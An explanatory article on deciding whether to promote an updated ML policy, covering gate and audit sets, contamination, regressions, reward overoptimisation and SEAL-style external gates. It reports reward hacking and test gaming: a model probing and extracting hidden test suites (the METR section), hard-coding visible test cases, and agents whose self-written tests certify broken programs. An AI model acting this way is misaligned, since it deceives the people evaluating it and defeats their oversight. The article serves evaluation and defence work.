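# Held-out tests, contamination checks and regression suites: deciding whether to promote an updated policy

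## What is being decided when an updated policy is promoted?

Promotion is the decision to replace the machine-learning system now in use with an updated version. A company faces this decision when it retrains a spam filter, fine-tunes a chatbot on its users' ratings or rewrites an AI agent's instructions. The update may have made the system better, worse, or better at some things and worse at others, so somebody has to look at evidence before the switch. Much of that evidence comes from held-out tests, which use tasks that played no part in producing the update. Contamination checks test whether those tasks leaked into the update after all. A regression suite is a maintained set of tests for behaviour that was acceptable in the old version and that the update must preserve.

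A policy is whatever determines what a system does in a given situation. For a plain language model, the policy is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a model wrapped in software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Its policy also includes its tools, its code and its prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each task). The policy now in use is the incumbent, and the updated one proposed to replace it is the candidate. Training feedback is the rewards, ratings, test results or corrections that developers or a learning algorithm used to produce the update.

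An invented example illustrates the statistics throughout. A retailer runs a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. Customers rate their conversations, and the retailer's developers use the ratings to produce an updated agent. Before deciding whether to replace the current agent (the incumbent) with the updated one (the candidate), they give both the same 1,060 held-out customer-service tasks and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

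The ratings could have changed this agent in different ways. The developers might fine-tune the weights so that replies like the highly rated ones become more likely. They might notice that customers rate long answers poorly and add a line to the prompt that limits replies to three sentences. Or they might trace a run of bad ratings to wrong delivery dates and rewrite the code of the order-lookup tool, without changing the model or the prompt. In all these cases customers get an agent that behaves differently, and the same comparison applies. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define a system this broadly in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. A modification may change the prompt, code, tools, training procedure or model parameters, and they evaluate the complete resulting agent.

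Some changes seem riskier than others. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, rates changes to an agent's scripts and tool-use procedures as a moderate risk, changes to prompts and routing as moderate to high, and changes to weights as high. These ratings are one author's judgement in a position paper without experiments. They are a plausible guide to how far a change's effects may spread, but they don't justify approving a prompt edit without scrutiny, since one added sentence can alter every conversation the agent has.

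### What a test can estimate

The quantity that matters for promotion is performance on the intended tasks. Sun and colleagues write it as an expected value. Let Q be the distribution of tasks the system is meant to handle, let W be a task drawn from Q, and let s(A, W) be the score of system A on that task, between 0 and 1. The true performance of A is then

V(A) = E[s(A, W)],

the average score A would get over endlessly many draws from Q. The true improvement of candidate B over incumbent A is V(B) − V(A). If every attempt either passes or fails, V(A) is simply the probability that A passes a randomly drawn task. Where a policy behaves a little differently each time, the expectation averages over that randomness too.

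Nobody can observe V(A), because the customer-service agent's intended tasks include questions that customers will ask next month, and the retailer has only a finite sample of tasks to test on. If a policy truly passes 70% of the intended tasks, the number it passes in a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a result of 65 or 75 would be quite ordinary. Suppose the team promotes whichever policy scores higher, and the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Apart from ties, the candidate will score higher half the time by chance.

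Giving both policies the same tasks removes part of this noise, because a hard task is then hard for both. The evaluator subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each task. With pass/fail marking, the difference is 1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if they agree. The average of these differences estimates V(B) − V(A), and a larger sample reduces the likely error.

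Using a larger sample does not correct for choosing the wrong tasks. If the retailer drew all its test tasks from the weeks before it began selling abroad, a million of them would measure performance on the old business very precisely but provide little information about how the candidate handles customs charges. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks did not influence the candidate, so access to the data needs rules.

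### Who may see which data

Four kinds of data enter the process, distinguished by who can access them and what they influence rather than by their content. The same customer conversation could be used as any of the four, but using it as one may make it unfit for another.

| Data | Who may see it | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training process and the developers | The content of the update |
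| Development set | The developers and any automated optimiser, as often as they like | Which changes they try, and which candidate they put forward |
| Gate set | Whoever runs the promotion test, but not the developers or the optimiser | The promotion decision |
| Audit set | A separate keeper | No promotion decision, only the later check on whether those decisions were right |

Developers use the development set to find failures, fix them and look again. This inflates its scores, since developers keep the changes that happened to do well on it. The gate set is therefore a sample that developers have not been tuning against. But using it to select candidates also introduces bias, because a candidate may have passed partly by luck. An audit set is not used in that selection, so it can show how often the gate let the wrong candidate through.

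Sun and colleagues' experiment has this structure. A small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover, over 200 rounds. The program trained on 50,000 examples, and the proposer got its feedback from a development set of 20,000. For the promotion decisions, each run drew 2,000 or 10,000 examples from a separate pool of 60,000. Another 50,000 examples, which overlapped with none of the others, served only to measure how much the promoted programs had truly improved. Few companies with a customer-service agent could set aside that much data, and a classification task with known answers is much easier to audit than a conversation.

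The names for these sets vary between sources, which causes confusion. Yang recommends a public development set, a "private validation set" for promotion decisions (a gate set), a hidden final test (closest to an audit set) and a rotating set of tests built from verified past failures (a regression suite). Other teams use "validation set" for data that their developers consult every day. Asking who has seen the data and how they used the results is safer than trusting the label.

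The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), a US bank regulator, advised banks in its guidance on model risk that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing it and should have no stake in whether it passes. The same reasoning applies to an automated optimiser, because its proposals depend on the scores it receives. Yang therefore treats the learning agent as an untrusted proposer and keeps the test suites and thresholds outside its control.

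Contamination occurs when the policy, or the process that produced it, is exposed to held-out tasks or their answers. Suppose one of the retailer's 1,060 tasks comes from a real conversation about a double charge, and the customer's rating of that conversation was used as training feedback. The candidate may pass the task because training rewarded that reply, so the pass is weak evidence of how it would handle another double charge.

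A regression is something the incumbent did acceptably that the candidate does worse. Suppose the incumbent asks for an order number before it issues a refund, but the candidate, after learning from customers who rated quick refunds highly, sometimes skips the question. The candidate could still have a higher average score. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model whose overall accuracy rose by 1% while its accuracy for one country fell by 50%. Such regressions are easy to miss because, if a country supplies 1% of the tasks, a fall of 50 percentage points there lowers the overall score by only half a point.

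### Two errors and what they cost

A promotion decision can go wrong in two ways. False promotion means promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on the intended tasks, so that V(B) − V(A) is zero or negative. Wrongful rejection means keeping the incumbent when the candidate is better. Sun and colleagues also allow a stricter standard, which counts a promotion as false if the improvement is smaller than some margin the team cares about. This standard makes sense when switching takes substantial resources.

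In the forest-cover experiment, up to 20.7% of the promotions made under the competing methods were false. That figure comes from long automated searches that reused the same evaluation data. Such reuse needs its own error control, and the figure is not a base rate for a team that tests one candidate a month.

For a given test, a stricter threshold for promotion reduces false promotions and increases wrongful rejections. How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the candidate is no better. Let F be the cost of a false promotion and R the cost of a wrongful rejection. Promoting has an expected cost of qF and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)R, so promotion is the cheaper choice when

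q < R / (F + R).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the team should promote whenever improvement is more likely than not. If a false promotion is 99 times as harmful, it should promote only when q is below 1 in 100. The rule is crude because teams rarely know F and R, and a single F gives the same weight to promoting a marginally worse candidate as to promoting a dangerous one. But it shows why one threshold cannot suit every system.

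Consider a change to the order in which a help page lists its articles. A false promotion delays some customers by a few seconds, and the team can undo it the same afternoon. Wrongful rejections may matter more here, because a team that demands overwhelming proof for every small change will make very few changes. Breck and colleagues point out that models also go stale, and that data change quickly in fields such as content recommendation and finance, so keeping the incumbent has a downside too.

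In a system that sorts emergency calls by urgency, a false promotion could delay an ambulance, and rolling back the update would not undo the harm. This justifies demanding strong evidence before promotion, provided the incumbent is tolerable. If the incumbent has a known fault that endangers callers, wrongful rejection is dangerous too, and it may be sensible to restrict the system's use while testing continues. The OCC's guidance similarly said that when validation found significant deficiencies in a model, banks should either not use it or use it only under very tight constraints until they had resolved them.

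US bank regulators have kept the underlying principle. In a letter dated 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ties the rigour of testing to a model's complexity and its importance to the business, and allows more limited testing where a model has less impact. It sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

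### Where the practice comes from

Lenders were comparing incumbents with challengers long before developers fine-tuned chatbots. In champion-challenger testing, the champion is the current way of making a decision, such as whom to offer a higher credit limit. *Adaptive Control*, from the US credit-scoring company FICO, describes a challenger as differing from the champion in a defined, measurable way and handling a small percentage of live transactions. If the challenger does better, it becomes the new champion and faces challengers of its own. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* cites the company's TRIAD credit-management system, launched in the mid-1980s, as one that put the method into operation. Both are a vendor's accounts of its own field, but the method is still in use, and *PDx* (2025) applies continuous champion-challenger modelling to forecasts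 of default in digital lending.

A champion-challenger test on live transactions measures performance on the tasks that matter, but it exposes real customers to a challenger that may be worse. Banks can avoid some of that exposure by running models side by side. The OCC recommended that banks compare the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model with what actually happened. If the adjusted model did not outperform the original, the bank would probably have to change it further or redesign it before replacing the original. This works well for forecasts because the bank can observe the outcome whichever model it relied on. It works less well for a customer-service agent because the customer's next message depends on what the agent just wrote.

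Breck and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, set out 28 tests and monitoring practices for production machine learning and interviewed 36 teams about them. One test requires an automated system to "either bless the model or veto it" after training and before the model affects real traffic. They recommend comparing the model closely with the previous version to catch a sudden drop in quality, and checking it against a looser fixed threshold on validation data to catch slow decline over many versions. A team that compared each model only with the previous version could accept ten successive one-point losses, each within tolerance, and end up ten points down.

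Breck and colleagues recommend a canary stage, in which the new model serves a small fraction of traffic that grows as long as the model works as expected, and a rollback procedure that operators practise in advance. These measures come after the held-out test because, they note, validation data are always older than live inputs. Adoption at Google was uneven, with no test in their rubric in place at more than 80% of the teams.

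The rubric mainly addressed supervised models that train continuously and return quick predictions, such as a model that estimates whether a user will click on an advertisement. Developers of such a model can often check a prediction within seconds. An agent that learns from ratings is harder to evaluate, because a customer can give a high rating to a refund that the retailer should not have paid.

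## Why is a better score on the training feedback not enough?

Suppose the retailer's updated agent earns an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 on its training conversations, where the incumbent earned 4.2. The rating can rise without customers getting better service, for at least three reasons. The updated agent may have memorised the training conversations. It may have learned to exploit errors in the ratings. Or, if it has some control over how the retailer tests it, it may have changed the test.

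These causes need different remedies. Fresh tasks expose memorisation, because a memorised reply won't help in a conversation the agent hasn't seen, but they won't reveal that the agent has exploited a rating error if the retailer marks them with the same faulty ratings. Neither fresh tasks nor better marking will help if the agent can choose the tasks or rewrite the marking scheme.

### Memorised cases

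A program could store every training conversation with its best-rated reply and return that reply whenever the same conversation came up again. It would score perfectly on the training data but have no reply to a new conversation. Real updates are rarely this extreme. They usually combine some general improvement with some fitting to particular cases, and the training score counts both together.

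Ratings on new conversations help distinguish general improvement from memorisation. If customers rate the candidate 4.3 on new conversations and the incumbent still gets 4.2, only 0.1 of the 0.4 gain seen on the training feedback carried over. Memorisation can also happen without a change to the weights, such as when a developer pastes highly rated conversations into the prompt as examples, or adds a special case to the order-lookup code for the one order number that kept failing.

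Statisticians call this overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite set of cases, and the aim is to do well on all the others. Testing on new conversations from the same shop is enough to detect overfitting, but not to tell whether the agent has learned habits that only suit its training environment.

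### Errors in the feedback

Training a language model on human preferences usually takes far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and optimise the policy against its predictions. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for the person. Optimisation tends to push the policy towards the reward model's mistakes, because a reply that it overrates earns as much reward as a good one.

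Measuring the damage used to be expensive because it took many human judgements of the replies' quality. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. Then they optimised GPT-3 language models against a proxy while tracking both the proxy score and the gold score.

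They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the weights stay as they were. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. To say how far either method had moved the policy π from its starting point π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

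where the average runs over replies y from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the old one would seldom have written. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the initial policy, they fitted these curves:

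Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast optimisation improves the replies at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. The quality of the replies peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, more optimisation makes the replies worse. The quality formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

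With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 148 replies gives d = 2 and a gold gain of 1, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75. The proxy score still rises, because the top score among 22,000 replies is on average higher than among 148, so a team that looked only at the proxy score would prefer the worse system.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000.

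It may seem odd that the gold score falls rather than levelling off. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among replies with proxy score s, the average true quality is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, a reply with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true quality of 2. A reply with a proxy score of 6 is still better on average than one with a score of 4.

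True quality can fall only if the proxy becomes misleading for the replies that optimisation produces. Customers in the retailer's data rated long answers poorly, so a reward model might learn that shorter is always better. That rule works reasonably well for replies of three to ten sentences, but optimisation pushes the agent towards three-word replies, which were very rare in the data and for which the rule is wrong. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure outside the proxy's training range is the main cause of the decline, though this is their interpretation of the curves and they did not isolate the cause by experiment.

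Larger proxies and more preference data raised the gold score and reduced its decline after the peak. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. This penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, although this result may depend on the experimental settings. Someone therefore still has to decide when to stop, and the proxy score doesn't show when the gold score has passed its peak.

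The experiment probably leaves out part of the problem. Its gold model stands in for people's judgements, which can differ from what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating to models that can.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified problem in which the true quality of each possible reply follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the expected gain cannot exceed

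σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Only more comparisons can.

Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. Plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the experiment is better evidence that growth is slow than that this exact formula is right. They also selected or reweighted sampled replies rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. Still, a retailer with a few thousand ratings should be suspicious of a candidate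 whose predicted rating has risen sharply.

The problem remains when a program, rather than a reward model, computes the reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on such rewards, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Visible tests, hidden tests and exploits

Coding agents often receive test results as feedback, which makes exploited errors fairly easy to look for. Developers write two sets of tests from the same specification, then show the agent one set and hide the other.

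Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to repair the order-lookup tool so that it returns the right delivery date for any order. The agent can see ten tests, each with a different order. It could pass all ten by fixing the date calculation, or by writing a table of the ten order numbers and their dates. Forty hidden tests with other orders would show which it had done. If the new tool passes all the visible tests and 26 of the hidden ones, the gap between the two pass rates is 35 percentage points.

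A gap like this doesn't establish that the agent cheated. Perhaps none of the visible tests involved a public holiday, and the agent made an honest mistake about holidays. Somebody has to read the code to find out. The answer hardly matters for the promotion decision, since the tool gives wrong dates either way, but it affects what the developers should fix. The absence of a gap is also weak evidence if the specification is wrong, because both sets of tests then contain the same error.

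Hidden tests must also stay hidden from an agent that may search for them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

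METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
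| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the post under a non-disclosure agreement, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

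The same ambiguity can reverse a promotion decision. For example, the incumbent might pass 70 of 100 tasks, while the candidate passes 66 properly and another 8 through an exploit. The incumbent wins 70 to 66 if exploits count as failures, but the candidate wins 74 to 70 if they count as passes. If the team drops those 8 tasks and the incumbent had passed 6 of them, the candidate wins 66 to 64. A team that chooses among these rules after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict it wants.

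The rule therefore has to be in place before the test. So does the method of detecting exploits, because an undetected exploit counts as a success under every rule. Counting exploits as failures seems the best default for promotion. It may understate what the candidate could have done honestly, which matters a lot to an evaluator assessing how dangerous a model might be. But the retailer is deciding what its customers will get, and an agent that uses an exploit has not done the task. Reporting the number of exploits separately is also useful, since an agent that learns to cheat on tests may start to misbehave elsewhere.

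The instructions and surrounding software also need to be the same for both policies. METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat, so a change in wording between two tests could be mistaken for a change in the policy.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code. People don't have time to write new tests after every edit, so the obvious shortcut is to let the agent maintain the tests too. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when agents do this.

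Their agents were language models that wrote programs to play Atari video games. The models' weights never changed. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the agent read its current program, its tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured how well the program actually played over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These hidden games had altered dynamics, such as a chance that the previous action would repeat.

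Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games. All 35 programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score for every game, but its Seaquest program scored zero and its Pong program lost every point.

The comparison with random play makes the results sound slightly worse than they are. Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where random play scores −20.7, barely above the minimum of −21, so those programs were about as useless as random play. The altered dynamics also put the agents at a disadvantage, since they could not have written tests for conditions they didn't know about. But a deployed agent meets unfamiliar conditions too, so this is a reason to distrust self-written tests.

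Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never found a good way to play from agents that found one and then lost it. The second failure is more troubling for anyone who promotes updates. In one unprotected run of the brick-breaking game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its self-test pass rate stayed close to 1.

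This doesn't require any intention to cheat. An agent that wrongly believes the ball always rebounds at the same angle will build that assumption into both its program and its tests. Examining its own work carefully won't help much if the evidence it has looks the same whether an edit is good or bad.

Guo and colleagues give this a precise form. Let a be the probability that a gate rejects an edit that did no harm, and b the probability that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

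a + b ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that harmless and harmful edits give to the same observable event. If no observation is more than 10 percentage points likelier after a harmless edit than after a harmful one, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.9. The result is conditional. Where self-written tests do distinguish good edits from bad ones, TV is large and the limit allows both errors to be small.

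Their remedy is a procedure they call SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent can keep writing tests for its own use, but they no longer decide what to accept. Instead, the surrounding software runs the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games and averages their scores. If the incumbent's average is b and the candidate's is c, it accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|).

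Here δ is a minimum allowance for noise, and ρ sets an allowance proportional to the incumbent's score. With invented values of b = 12, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the candidate needs at least 10.8. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the candidate passed and never sees the hidden games or the scores.

This comparison works as a gate set, although Guo and colleagues call it an audit. The separate games that measured real performance correspond to an audit set.

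The rule is weaker than a normal standard for promotion because it allows a candidate that is no better than the current policy, or even a little worse. Over many rounds, these small losses can add up to the slow decline that Breck and colleagues' fixed threshold guards against.

To find out which parts of SEAL matter, Guo and colleagues ran six models on Breakout under six sets of rules, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average real score of the final program.

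| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial baseline | Self-written tests decide, with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
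| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests did not solve the problem, and neither did requiring the program to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models, both rules gave worse results than no protection. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong thing, and a program can beat a trivial baseline even after losing most of its predecessor's abilities.

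SEAL beat the unprotected version for every model, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Doubao's average of 35.1 comes from three runs whose best and worst results were 52 points apart. The conditions also differed in how many candidates the agent could propose, so some of the gain could have come from extra searching.

A smaller trial with four models gave every condition the same number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when self-written tests decided whether to roll back an update, and 15.4 under SEAL. All three conditions reached similar peak scores, so the protected agents finished higher mainly because they kept their improvements. Rollback with self-written tests accounted for 6.2 points of SEAL's 7.7-point gain over no protection, and the external audit on hidden games added only 1.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, self-written tests with rollback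 did very slightly better than SEAL.

This makes the case for an external test weaker than it appears from the larger table, at least in Breakout. Self-written tests may catch many of the worst edits if something forces the agent to follow their results. The trial with equal proposals did not include Doubao, for which the same rule scored 7.6 against SEAL's 35.1.

Secrecy seems to matter as well. The last column of the table shows that when the system told the agents their numerical audit scores, five of the six models did worse and none did better. Doubao fell from 35.1 to 12.7. This is probably because agents that see a score try to raise it, so the audit becomes another proxy. Three runs per model are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the direction is consistent, and withholding the scores takes almost no effort. Even an accept or reject decision reveals a little about the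 hidden set, which becomes important when a team uses the same set many times.

In three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 1. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs scored −21 with or without SEAL. A gate can only stop an agent from discarding a good policy that it has already found.

The gate also made a clear mistake, a false promotion, in a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score on the intended task by more than a fifth, from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. Those rejections were probably right, but they left the worse program in place.

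No one had tampered with anything. The hidden games were a finite sample, and they ranked two programs in the wrong order. A larger sample would make that less likely if the cause was chance, but not if the hidden games differed systematically from the ones that counted. Atari is also a favourable setting for such a gate, because the game supplies an exact score. The retailer would have to define a good conversation before it could build even a small audit of this kind.

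## What should be held out, and how should the data be split?

A held-out test shows how a policy handles new cases, but cases can be new in different ways. A conversation can be new even though the customer, wording and refund rule are all familiar. To claim that the candidate serves new customers well, the retailer has to test it on customers whose conversations were not used in the update.

Shuffling all the conversations and holding some out at random won't achieve this, because most regular customers will end up on both sides of the split. Suppose the retailer holds out each conversation independently with probability t, and a customer has had k conversations. The chance that a held-out conversation has at least one other from the same customer in the training data is

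1 − t^(k−1).

If a retailer holds out a random fifth of its conversations, many of the customers in the test set will also be in the training set. For a held-out conversation from a customer with two conversations, the chance that the other one is in the training set is 80%. For a customer with five, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 99.8%. The test is therefore a poor measure of how the policy handles new customers, even though no conversation is in both sets. Assigning all of each customer's conversations to the same set fixes this.

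### Choosing what to keep apart

The same reasoning applies to other units. For each split, the table lists the claim it supports and a leak that splitting items at random would not prevent.

| Unit kept on one side | Claim it supports | Leak that a random item split misses |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The policy handles new items that resemble the training items | One complaint, sent by both email and chat, counts as two items |
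| User or conversation | It handles people or conversations it hasn't met | A test item is the fifth message of a conversation whose third message was in training |
| Task template | It handles requests with an unfamiliar structure | Training includes "Refund order 1182" and the test includes "Refund order 7345" |
| Code repository | It can work on an unfamiliar codebase | A training copy of the code already contains the repair that a test task asks for |
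| Time | It copes with what happens after training | Training includes the second day of a courier strike and the test covers the first |
| Environment | Its skills carry over to different tools or rules | Every test task uses the order-lookup tool from training, including its quirks |
| Source of feedback | The improvement isn't specific to one set of raters or one reward model | The reward model that trained the policy also scores the test, with the same errors |

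Developers can easily split data by the wrong unit without noticing. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026) describes such a mistake in a project to recognise songs in live recordings. Each row contained a pair of performances, and no pair appeared in both the training and test data. But performance A could be in a training pair with B and a test pair with C. Preference data have the same structure, since one reply may appear in several comparisons.

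Splitting by file would have failed too, because the same concert can exist as several files with different formats and track boundaries. Even splitting by track leaves songs from one concert on both sides of the split, so a program that seems to recognise a song may partly be recognising the sound of that concert. The developer eventually grouped recordings by performance and concert before splitting them.

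A training task can leak the answer to a test task from the same repository. A coding task often consists of a copy of a program from just before a bug was fixed, plus tests that the fix must pass. If a test task asks for a fix made in March, a training task built from the June version of the program contains the answer. The two tasks can concern different bugs, so a search for duplicate task descriptions would miss the leak. Holding out the whole repository prevents it.

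A held-out source of feedback could be raters who didn't supply the training ratings, or a reward model trained on other people's judgements. Gao and colleagues used their gold model this way, to score replies from a policy optimised against a proxy. Different sources can still make the same mistake. If both groups of raters see only the conversation, neither can tell that the agent approved a refund for an order that never existed, so the retailer should also check the order records.

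A stricter split isn't always better. If four in five of next month's conversations will come from returning customers, testing only on new customers may understate how well the agent will do. The retailer could test both groups and weight the results by each group's expected share of conversations. With pass rates of 74% for returning customers and 66% for new ones, the expected overall rate is 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 66 = 72.4%. The retailer should still report the 66% for new customers, especially if it plans to expand.

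### Unseen levels and unseen games

Video games let researchers measure how much the choice of split matters. Researchers commonly tested game-playing agents in their training environments, which made memorisation hard to tell from skill. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to separate the two. The agent must get past obstacles to collect a coin at the end of each level. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

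They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, and repeated the experiment five times. These are the average success rates for the better of their two main network designs.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
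|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on only 100 levels had the best training score but failed a third of the new levels. The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes.

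*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The lower figure in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, 500 to 1,000 levels, is roughly where agents begin to generalise to new levels.

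In another Procgen experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and returned to the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the early levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. The retailer could make the same mistake with a simulated customer who always asks the same questions in the same order.

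All these test levels came from the same generators as the training levels, so they support a claim about new levels of a familiar game, but not about a new game. The organisers of a 2020 competition therefore created four games for evaluating entries, alongside the 16 public ones, as described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

The distinction also matters for language models. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in some environments and tested them in others. Most agents improved in unfamiliar environments, but by less than in the ones they had trained on. Some got worse. After training on BabyAI, a simple world in which an agent follows instructions, models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 3.23 points in other environments. Their score on WebShop, a simulated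 online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25, a loss that testing on new BabyAI tasks could not have revealed.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reports two very different held-out results for a small language model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world. The model succeeded in 66.7% of unseen ALFWorld environments but only 5.7% of shopping tasks in WebShop. Because both sets of tasks were held out, a reader would learn almost nothing from the summary "it did well on held-out data". To judge whether the training helped with shopping, one would also need the model's WebShop score from before training.

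A promotion decision should compare the candidate with the incumbent separately on familiar and held-out types of task, rather than compare the candidate's own scores on the two, because a low score on an unfamiliar type can still be an improvement. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model on four types of ALFWorld task and held out two others. The trained model succeeded in 58.1% and 36.0% of the tasks of the held-out types, about 15 points more on each than prompting without this training, which achieved 42.8% and 21.2%.

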